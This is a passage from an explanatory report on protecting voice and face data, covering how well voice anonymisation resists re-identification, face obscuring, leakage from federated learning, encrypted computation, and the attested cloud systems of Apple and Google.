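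Companies should assume the second kind of attacker, because disguising software is often public and an employee may know which product the company uses. *LiveAnon* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that disguises a voice during a conversation, with a half-second delay. The equal error rate was 48.8% for an attacker whose model had learned from ordinary speech, but 32.3% for one whose model had learned from disguised speech. It was 18.0% in a newer test, which uses a model that has also learned from a large amount of other converted speech. On that test, the three-step system described above scored 15.3% and undisguised speech scored 4.8%.

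LiveAnon also raised the share of words transcribed incorrectly from 1.8% to 4.3% and cut emotion recognition accuracy from 70% to 44%. Kim and colleagues ran it on a powerful desktop graphics card, so it isn't ready for a smart speaker.

Stronger attacks have also shown that some of the 2024 systems disguise voices less well than their original results suggested. Researchers built better attackers for a follow-up competition and tried them on four of the systems that had equal error rates above 40%, including the random mix in the table. All four rates fell to around 20%. The researchers didn't attack the pure text method.

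Even a perfect disguise would do little to hide a customer from a company whose app she has logged in to, because her account identifies her. A disguise is more useful against people who get the recording later, such as a reviewer, a thief or another company that wants it for training. Rahman and colleagues found that a disguised recording may still reveal the speaker's accent and gender.

### How an average hides the people most at risk

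An equal error rate describes a whole group of speakers, and some of them may be much easier to identify than the rate suggests. Suppose an attacker tests two disguises. For each, he compares five pairs of recordings from the same person and five pairs from different people, and gets these similarity scores:

| | Same person | Different people |
|---|---|---|
| Disguise A | 0.59, 0.56, 0.53, 0.47, 0.44 | 0.60, 0.54, 0.48, 0.45, 0.42 |
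| Disguise B | 0.95, 0.56, 0.53, 0.47, 0.44 | 0.60, 0.54, 0.48, 0.45, 0.42 |

With a threshold of 0.50, the attacker misses two of the five true matches and accepts two of the five false ones under either disguise, so the equal error rate is 40% for both. If he acts only on scores above 0.90, disguise A exposes nobody, but disguise B exposes one person, whose score is far above that of any false match. The equal error rate doesn't reflect this difference because it depends only on which side of the threshold each score falls, not on how far away it is.

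An attacker who wants to blackmail someone needs to identify only a few speakers, but he must be sure of each match. Tsaprazlis, Lertpetchpun and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *VoxGuard* that researchers should measure how many speakers an attacker can identify while making almost no false matches.

They borrow their standard from differential privacy, a mathematical way to limit what an output reveals about any one person. For any two speakers *i* and *j*, and any disguised output *s*, it requires that

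$$P(s \mid i)\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(s \mid j)+\delta$$

Here ε is the privacy loss and δ is a small allowance for failures. If ε is close to zero, the output is almost equally likely whoever was speaking, so an attacker learns very little from it. A large ε allows some outputs to point strongly to one person.

Tsaprazlis and colleagues tested a disguise from the 2024 competition by giving an attacker between one and 200 disguised recordings of a known speaker and asking the attacker whether a new disguised recording came from the same person. The attacker used either an off-the-shelf recognition model or one trained further on disguised speech. To use the known recordings, the attacker either averaged their embeddings or compared the new recording with each one and kept the highest score.

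These are the results on real speech for the model with further training. The last column gives the share of true matches the attacker found at a threshold that let through only one false pair in 10,000.

| Known recordings | Method | Equal error rate | True matches found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Average | 36.3% | 0.18% |
| 30 | Highest score | 35.1% | 18.8% |
| 200 | Average | 36.5% | 0.28% |
| 200 | Highest score | 20.8% | 52.8% |

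With 30 recordings, averaging and keeping the highest score have almost the same equal error rate, but keeping the highest score finds about a hundred times as many true matches. Averaging probably dilutes the one recording in which the disguise happened to leave a strong trace of the speaker. A true pair was nearly 1,900 times as likely to pass as a false one at the strict threshold, but less than twice as likely at the equal-error threshold.

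The exact percentages are uncertain because the strict threshold allowed only about five false matches in the whole test, but a hundredfold gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If the attacker searched 1,000 people for one speaker at the rates for 30 recordings, about a third of the matches would still be wrong.

VoxGuard also tests whether disguising a voice hides the speaker's gender and accent. An attacker who compared embeddings directly learned almost nothing about either, but a simple classifier inferred both almost perfectly from disguised speech. This result may overstate the danger, because the researchers chose replacement voices with particular genders and accents, and the classifier may partly have recognised those rather than the original speaker's.

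Dufour, Magron and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Per-Speaker Analysis of Re-identification Risk in Speech Anonymization*, measured the risk for each person instead of only the average. They disguised the speech of 4,949 volunteers with two systems, then had three attackers try to pick each person out of groups of 21 to 22,024. Many people were never identified, and many others were identified every time. With one clip of about five seconds, the attackers rarely identified most people, but with five clips they identified most people in every attempt.

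Which speakers are most at risk depends on the disguise, the attacker and the number of clips. Only five speakers were among the easiest to identify in all 18 combinations of these, while 87% were among the easiest in at least one. A company therefore can't test its customers once to learn which ones to warn and which ones are safe.

A mathematical guarantee would avoid some of this guesswork. *DP-VOXLET* (2026) describes a disguise with provable privacy, and reports an equal error rate of up to 41.2% on the 2024 test. Only six of that competition's 36 systems scored above 40%, and none had a guarantee. But the strength of a guarantee depends on its privacy parameter, ε, and it covers only the information that the mathematics describes, so a speaker can still reveal her identity by saying her name.

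### Blurring, replacing and matching faces

Hiding a face is also vulnerable to attackers who know the method. Software may recognize a blurred face even when a human viewer can't. In 2016 the computer scientists Richard McPherson, Reza Shokri and Vitaly Shmatikov trained neural networks on blurred and pixelated faces, and the networks could often identify which of the people in the training data appeared in a new obscured picture. Covering the face with a solid black box removes the information completely, but it also removes the person's expression and gaze direction.

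Software can instead replace the face with a synthetic one that has the same pose and lighting, much as voice anonymisation keeps the words and changes the voice. The picture still looks natural, so a developer can use it to train a camera's software to detect pedestrians. But the software that replaces faces has to find every face first, and missing one in a single frame of a video may be enough to identify the person. People can also be identified by their clothes, their walk or the house they are leaving.

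When a service needs to recognise a face, the device can do the matching itself, as a phone does when it unlocks a banking app. The phone keeps its owner's faceprint in a protected part of its hardware.

A bank can build on this without receiving any biometric data. When the customer registers her phone, it creates a pair of linked keys, keeps the private one and gives the bank the public one. At each login the bank sends a random number. The phone checks her face, then uses the private key to sign the number, and the bank checks the signature with the public key. A thief who stole the bank's records would get public keys, which can't be used to reconstruct a face.

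When a phone checks a customer's face, the bank learns only that the phone accepted someone. If a thief knows her passcode and adds his own face to the phone, some banking apps may accept him too. The phone's check also can't show that a new customer is the person in her passport, so it doesn't replace the selfie check when she opens an account.

### Which services stop working?

| What the company receives | What can still work | What usually stops working |
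|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Dictation, simple commands, unlocking a phone | Live information, and tasks that need a very large model |
| A transcript | Searches, reminders, draft medical notes | Voice checks, judging tone, replaying the audio to settle a dispute |
| Selected measurements of sound | Detecting alarms or coughs | Transcription, voice checks |
| A disguised voice | Transcription, some analysis of emotion | Voice checks, fraudster watchlists |
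| A blurred or synthetic face | Counting people, noticing a visitor | Naming the visitor, checking an ID, diagnosing a genetic condition |
| A yes-or-no answer from a phone's face check | Logging in to an existing account | Opening an account, searching for known fraudsters |

Disguising a voice conflicts with verifying it, and no technical fix can entirely remove the conflict. If a bank could reliably recognise a disguised customer by comparing her with her earlier calls, a thief with the same recordings and software could recognise her too. The bank would have to verify her identity another way if nobody could recognise her voice. A secret key can help, as with revocable templates, but the customer or the bank then has to keep it safe.

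In medical screening, researchers have disguised the speech of people with speech disorders while preserving the signs that doctors need for a diagnosis. However, anyone else who obtains those recordings can look for the same signs.

### Training a model without collecting recordings

Companies also want recordings to improve their models. Federated learning lets them train on users' speech while the recordings stay on users' devices. The company sends a copy of its model to many phones. Each phone adjusts its copy using its owner's speech and sends back only the changes. The company then updates its model with the average of these changes.

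Suppose one number in the model is 0.50, and training on three phones changes it to 0.53, 0.49 and 0.54. The phones send the company the changes: +0.03, −0.01 and +0.04. The average is +0.02, so the company sets the number to 0.52. It does the same for millions of other numbers.

The model updates that phones send can reveal something about the people whose speech produced them. In *Personal Attribute Leakage in Federated Speech Models*, Al-Ali, Ghavamipour and colleagues (2025) simulated a company that follows the rules but studies each phone's update. Their attacker first trains copies of the model on public recordings of people whose attributes he knows. He summarises the numbers in each copy and averages these summaries for each group, such as native and non-native speakers. He then assigns a new update to the group it most resembles, without ever hearing the target's voice.

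The researchers tried this on three speech-recognition models, adjusting each copy of a model with a single recording. Every test had two possible answers, so random guessing would be right about half the time.

| Attribute | Correct, across the three models |
|---|---|
| Age (18–24 or 35–44) | 94–100% |
| Accent (native or non-native English) | 80–100% |
| Dysarthria, a speech disorder | 59–81% |
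| Emotion (calm or angry) | 52–83% |
| Gender | 46–64% |

Gender was the hardest attribute to infer here, although it is the easiest to read from a voiceprint. Al-Ali and colleagues suggest that the models had already learned from many men and women, so another example of either changed them little. An unfamiliar accent changes a model more, and in a recognisable direction.

To test this explanation, they first trained one model on 137 recordings covering ten accents. Before this training, the attack had identified the right accent out of ten at least 90% of the time. Afterwards, its accuracy was no more than 20% for any of them. But it still worked well on accents that weren't in the training recordings, such as Polish and Japanese.

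These experiments were small and controlled. The age test used 70 men, and everyone in the age, accent and gender tests read the same sentence. A real phone would usually train on many different sentences before sending an update, which might weaken or strengthen the pattern. The attacker also saw each phone's update separately, but companies can use cryptography to reveal only the sum of many phones' updates.

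Training on more accents first would protect more people and make the recogniser work better for them. But the company would need recordings from speakers of those accents, and it would have to collect them without relying on the protection they would be used to build.

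## Can a company prove that its servers cannot see or keep the recording?

An ambient scribe needs a language model that is too large to run on a phone, so a patient's words have to be sent to a server. Disguising her voice doesn't hide what she says, and she usually has to trust the company's account of what happens to her data there. Cryptography can reduce that need for trust by letting a server compute on data it can't read. This works well for comparing faces but is far too slow for drafting a medical note. For larger computations, Apple and Google use servers whose chips are meant to hide the data from the company running them and to prove which software is running. That proof is much better than a promise, but users still have to trust the companies that make the chips and write the software.

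### Splitting a secret between two servers

Secret sharing hides a number by splitting it into pieces. Suppose a phone uses two servers to multiply 7 by 3 without revealing the 7 to either. It splits 7 into 12 and −5, which add up to 7, and sends one piece to each server. The servers multiply their pieces by 3 and return 36 and −15. The phone adds these and gets 21.

A real system picks the pieces at random from a fixed range of whole numbers that wraps around like the hours on a clock. Someone who has only one piece then learns nothing about the secret (*CENTAUR*, 2024).

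A recording is also a list of numbers, and a neural network mostly multiplies and adds, so two servers can run a whole model this way. Multiplying two hidden numbers takes more work, for instance when the company wants to hide its model's parameters too. *SecureRouter* (2026) describes the standard method. The servers receive, in advance, pieces of two random numbers, *a* and *b*, and of their product, *c*. To multiply the hidden numbers *x* and *y*, they reveal only the differences ε = *x* − *a* and δ = *y* − *b*, then use their pieces to compute

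$$xy=c+\varepsilon b+\delta a+\varepsilon\delta$$

If *x* is 7, *y* is 4 and the random numbers are 2 and 3, then *c* is 6 and the differences are 5 and 1. The formula gives 6 + 15 + 2 + 5 = 28. Both servers see the 5 and the 1, but they can't work out the 7 or the 4 because they don't know the random numbers.

The servers have to exchange messages throughout the calculation, which makes it slow. They also must not collude, because anyone who has both pieces can add them to recover the recording. A smart-speaker company that ran both servers could do this, so the method needs at least two independent companies. *SecureRouter* also assumes that both companies follow the procedure, even if they are curious about the data. The advantage is that a thief who breaks into one company gets nothing useful, as *SPRINT* (Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann, 2026) points out.

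### Comparing faces that stay encrypted

Homomorphic encryption needs only one server. The server can add an encrypted 1 and an encrypted 2 to get an encrypted 3 without decrypting anything, and "fully" homomorphic schemes let it multiply as well.

This is enough to compare two faces. Suppose the lists in the earlier bank example were faceprints. The server stores E(2), E(1), E(2), and the customer's phone sends E(2), E(2), E(1). The server multiplies them position by position to get E(4), E(2), E(2), and adds these to get E(8). Whoever holds the key decrypts the 8 and divides it by 9, the product of the two lengths, to get a similarity of 0.89, while the server learns neither the faces nor the result.

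Checking whether the similarity exceeds a threshold is harder, because the server can only add and multiply. *Lightweight, Practical Encrypted Face Recognition with GPU Support* (De Micheli, Hafiz and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula built from those two operations that gives nearly 1 above the threshold and nearly 0 below it. A simpler formula, for a threshold of 0.5, is 3*x*² − 2*x*³. Applying it twice turns 0.8 into 0.97 and 0.2 into 0.03. Returning only "match" or "no match" also stops a dishonest user from reconstructing stored faces from the exact scores of many searches.

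De Micheli and colleagues' server searched tens of thousands of encrypted faces in under a second with one graphics processor, and 524,288 with a cluster of up to eight. These times exclude network time and work on the user's device. Encryption also makes the data much larger. One encrypted query is about five megabytes, roughly 2,400 times the size of the 512 numbers inside it, and 16,384 stored faces take up about 2.6 gigabytes instead of 34 megabytes. An earlier version of the method needed about 14 gigabytes more memory on the user's device, which would have ruled out most phones.

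Other systems are faster still. *IDFace* (2025) simplifies the faceprints and then searches a million encrypted ones in 126 milliseconds, about twice as long as the same search without encryption. For a single comparison, *CipherFace* (2025) reports that encryption adds about 38 milliseconds to a process that takes 1.6 seconds. Encryption need not reduce accuracy either. In *Multimodal Privacy-Preserving Entity Resolution with Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2026), the equal error rate was the same with and without it.

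So a bank could reasonably have a vendor store and compare customers' faceprints without letting the vendor read them. The bank must still decide who holds the decryption key. If the bank holds it, it can decrypt every faceprint, but if the customer's phone does, the bank has to trust the phone's report that the face matched. The phone also has to compute the embedding. A system called CryptoFace does this on the server under encryption, but De Micheli and colleagues note that its search test involved only 128 faces.

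### Why speech is harder

Comparing two lists of numbers takes much less computation than running a model on a recording, as *Private Speech Classification with Secure Multiparty Computation* (2020) notes. A neural network also contains steps that homomorphic encryption can't perform directly, so engineers have to redesign the network. *Encrypted Speech Recognition using Deep Polynomial Networks* (2019) did this for a speech recogniser by building its network from additions and multiplications.

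Progress since then has been uneven. In *Quantized Approximate Signal Processing (QASP)*, Nguyen, Lesage and colleagues (2026) present what they call the first fully secure way to measure the frequencies in encrypted raw audio, which is only the first step in recognising speech. In *How Google is Making Private AI Practical with Homomorphic Encryption*, Kun (2026) describes a program that converts existing models to work on encrypted data, including one demonstration that detects a wake word. A speaker company could use a similar method for its second check on false activations. The device would decrypt the result and send the actual recording only if the result confirmed the wake word.

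Secret sharing has done better with speech. The software framework CrypTen let two parties predict the individual sounds in a recording faster than real time, according to its abstract, which is reproduced in *PreScience* (2026). Language models are much slower. A mid-sized model that normally answers in under a second can take more than 60 seconds, according to Help Net Security's *Researchers build an encrypted routing layer for private AI inference*. *CipherPrune* (2025), which presents a faster method, reports that an earlier one took about ten minutes to run GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on 128 tokens (words or parts of words).

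| Task | Method | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| Compare two faceprints | Homomorphic encryption | 38 milliseconds extra |
| Search a million faceprints | Homomorphic encryption | 126 milliseconds |
| Predict the sounds in speech | Secret sharing | Less than the length of the recording |
| Run a mid-sized language model | Secret sharing | Over a minute, instead of under a second |
| Run GPT-2 on 128 tokens | Both methods combined | About 10 minutes |

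A 15-minute consultation contains perhaps 2,000 words, about 20 times as many as that GPT-2 test, and an ambient scribe needs a far more capable model. An encrypted scribe is therefore not practical, although encrypted face matching is practical now and simple sound detection may be soon.

### How a phone checks a sealed server

A trusted execution environment avoids the slow mathematics. The server's processor encrypts the memory of a protected area and keeps the key inside the chip, so an administrator who inspects the machine from outside that area sees only encrypted data. Software inside the area can read the data, so an ordinary speech model runs there at close to its usual speed. The speech-recognition company Deepgram advertises a product of this general kind, made with Fortanix and NVIDIA, that hospitals and banks can run on their own premises.

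This protects a patient only if the software in the protected area behaves, so her device needs to know which software is there. Engineers call the process of proving this remote attestation. In a full version, the device and server go through these steps:

1. The server's hardware computes a "measurement" of its software, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character of the program. The chip signs the measurement with a secret key.
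2. The device checks the signature to make sure that a genuine chip produced it.
3. The device looks for the same measurement in a public log, to which the company can add entries but from which it can't remove any.
4. If everything matches, the device encrypts the recording so that only the protected area can open it, and sends it.

The log matters because the company could otherwise write a special version of the software to spy on one journalist, and its chips would accurately report that the version was running. With a log, her phone would connect to that version only if the company had published it, which would leave permanent evidence for other people to find.

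### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too complex for its devices, and set five requirements for it. The server must keep nothing from a request after answering it. Technical limits, rather than company policy, must enforce the privacy promises. Apple's staff must have no special access while the system is running. An attacker must not be able to single out one person's requests. Outsiders must be able to check that the system meets the other four requirements.

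To meet that last requirement, Apple promised to publish every version of the software its servers run, in a passage that Willison (2024) quotes. Apple devices send data only to servers that can prove they are running published software. SecurityWeek's *Apple Opens Private Cloud Compute for Public Security Inspection* reports that Apple also released a security guide and a virtual research lab. AppleInsider's *Apple offers Private Cloud Compute up for a security probe* reports that the company offered up to $1 million to anyone who could run their own code on the system with unrestricted permissions. iPhone owners benefit if other people inspect the code, even though few owners will read it themselves.

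In June 2026 Apple announced a new Siri that runs on a custom version of Google's Gemini model and on NVIDIA's chips (Stan, 2026, *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC*). According to *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026), some of Apple's requests now go to Google's data centres, on a platform the two companies built together. Apple still controls the software, and its devices reject any version it hasn't approved. Apple also keeps a tamper-evident record of every machine involved, so that nobody can secretly replace one. For parts that could leak data, it requires proof from at least two independent chip vendors.

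Apple said it would add these protections gradually during a summer preview, so the earliest users didn't have all of them. Its announcement mentions complex reasoning and the use of other apps, but doesn't specify whether a spoken request reaches these servers as audio or only as text.

### Google's Private AI Compute

Google launched a similar system in November 2025. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) lists "audio context", encrypted messages and the contents of a phone's screen among the data the system might process. According to Google's *Private AI Compute*, at launch the system helped the Recorder app on Pixel phones summarise transcriptions in more languages and helped the phones' Magic Cue feature make more timely suggestions. Relays run by other companies hide the phone's internet address from Google's servers, and anonymous tokens show that the phone is allowed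 to use the service without identifying its owner. Owners can see in their phone's network log when it has used the system.

The first version of Google's system required more trust than Apple's. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), a review Google commissioned from the security firm NCC Group, describes how the phone decides whether to send data. The phone relies on a key built into its software, and Google's internal systems let a server use the matching secret key only after checking its measurement. The phone therefore depends on Google to check the server. Google also published only the measurements of its software, so outsiders could notice a change but not see what the software did, although hired auditors could see more.

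Anderson and colleagues concluded that the system protects users well against a rogue employee, and that their data could be exposed only if Google decided "as a whole organization" to expose it. They considered this unavoidable because Google designs the chips that run the model. Encrypted computation could solve the problem in theory, but they noted that it can handle only simple tasks, and modern AI takes millions to billions of times more computation than those.

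In September 2026 Google published a tamper-proof record of its server software and the results of another audit. Devices will be able to verify the software before they send anything, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users*. The same announcement, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026), introduced a lasting memory to a system that had until then erased everything at the end of each task. For example, Google plans to let an assistant remember instructions that someone viewed through smart glasses and show them later on a laptop.

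Google says it will encrypt this memory with keys held only on users' devices. That is strong protection, but weaker than keeping nothing. A court could order Google to preserve or hand over the encrypted memory, and investigators who obtained the user's phone might then be able to unlock it.

### Ways around the seal

With attestation, users must trust the chip's maker instead of the company's staff. If the maker's secret keys leaked, a thief could make an ordinary computer pass as a sealed one. In Apple's original design, Apple both made the chips and ran the servers. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) therefore argued that attestation gives users only limited guarantees, since Apple effectively owns the keys. Apple now requires proof from two vendors for some parts on Google's servers, which is a sensible response, though both vendors have an interest in keeping Apple's business.

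In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server can defeat some of this hardware, and chip makers generally don't claim to stop such attacks. The hardware therefore offers less reassurance about the operator, who has physical access, than about a remote hacker. Apple argues that even an intruder inside one of its facilities couldn't target a particular user, according to 9to5Mac. That would make it hard to go after one journalist, but it wouldn't protect people whose requests happened to reach the compromised machine.

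The log proves which software ran, but that software could still contain mistakes. The log also covers only the server, so an app on the phone could send one copy of a recording to a sealed server and another to an ordinary one, and the attestation would still succeed. NCC Group's review of Google's system excluded the phone apps and the AMD-based platform that protects several of the servers.

Even flawless encryption doesn't hide how long a message is or when a device sent it. Someone watching a clinic's internet connection could see that a phone had uploaded 40 minutes of audio instead of the usual ten. Studying such patterns is called traffic analysis. In 2008 Charles Wright and colleagues showed that they could often spot particular phrases in encrypted internet calls, because the compression software used more data for some sounds than for others. In 2025 Microsoft researchers used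 the size and timing of encrypted chatbot replies to pick out conversations about a chosen subject.

A device can hide these patterns by adding dummy data. But if a smart speaker pads every request to at least ten seconds, a two-second command uses five times as much data, and a twelve-second command is still noticeably longer than the rest.

Timing could also reveal who sent a request, even when a relay hides the user's address. If a phone sends a request to the relay and a request of the same size leaves for Google a moment later, someone watching both sides may guess that they are the same request. Anderson and colleagues found a timing weakness in Google's relay that might unmask users under particular conditions, though they rated it hard to exploit. Google replied that traffic from its many users makes requests difficult to match. This defence is presumably weaker when few people are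 using the service.

### Contracts, audits and certificates

Most clinics and banks still rely on paper. A hospital's contract may forbid its vendor to train models on recordings, but the vendor's engineers can break that rule without the hospital noticing. Mortensen (2025), in *The Unofficial Guide to Apple’s Private Cloud Compute*, asks whether a service is private because of a promise about data or because of technical limits on what it can do. The difference is clearest in what would have to go wrong for the operator to read a recording:

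| Protection | What would have to go wrong |
|---|---|
| Contract | The company or an employee breaks it |
| Audit or certificate | The auditor misses something, or the company changes its behaviour afterwards |
| Trusted execution environment | Someone finds a flaw in the chip or the software, or tampers with the machine |
| Secret sharing | The companies running the servers combine their pieces |
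| Homomorphic encryption | The operator obtains the key |

An audit is better than an unchecked promise, because outsiders look for problems that the company would rather not find. But it covers only what the auditors examined at the time. Ten NCC Group consultants spent a total of 100 working days reviewing Google's system, and their report warns that using NCC Group's services doesn't guarantee security. Certificates and standard control reports tend to be broader and shallower. Apple (2025) has published a control report on the system that prepares its Private Cloud Compute servers, covering the year to 31 July 2025. In such reports, managers state that their controls worked, and an accounting firm gives its opinion on that statement. A clean report is evidence that the company has good security practices, but it doesn't prove that nobody can get into the servers.

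Unlike hardware, a contract can require the vendor to report a breach, limit what happens to a finished medical note, and make someone pay for the damage. A hospital that bought a sealed scribe would therefore be unwise to drop the contract.

### What secrecy doesn't settle

A sealed server hides the recording from its operator, but it doesn't stop whoever receives the result from misusing it. Suppose an insurer sends its phone calls to a perfectly sealed server that scores callers for depression. Nobody at the cloud company can hear the calls, but the insurer still receives the scores and could use them against the callers.

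The caller's consent still matters just as much. California's ban on secretly recording confidential conversations has no exception for recordings that the vendor can't open. European law would probably still require explicit consent for a faceprint computed inside a sealed server, because the rule covers using the data to identify someone, even if no employee can look at the data. But the technology might help a vendor accused of wiretapping. Under California's capability test, the vendor could argue that it had no way to use the calls for its own purposes.

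Keeping data secret on servers may also encourage companies to process more of it. Sullivan (2026) reports in *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence* that the new Siri needs deep access to personal data that Apple had walled off for years. Much of what is on a phone concerns other people, such as a friend who described her divorce in a voice message. The phone's owner can check the server's credentials before the message is sent there, but the friend may not know that it left the phone.

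If a server keeps nothing, it has no audio to check a disputed medical note against. Google could use the anonymous statistics it collects from its system to learn that a model often fails, but not to learn what one patient told her doctor.

Bystanders gain the least from hiding data from the server. Even if a doorbell compared encrypted faceprints on a server that couldn't read them, the homeowner would still get an alert naming the courier.
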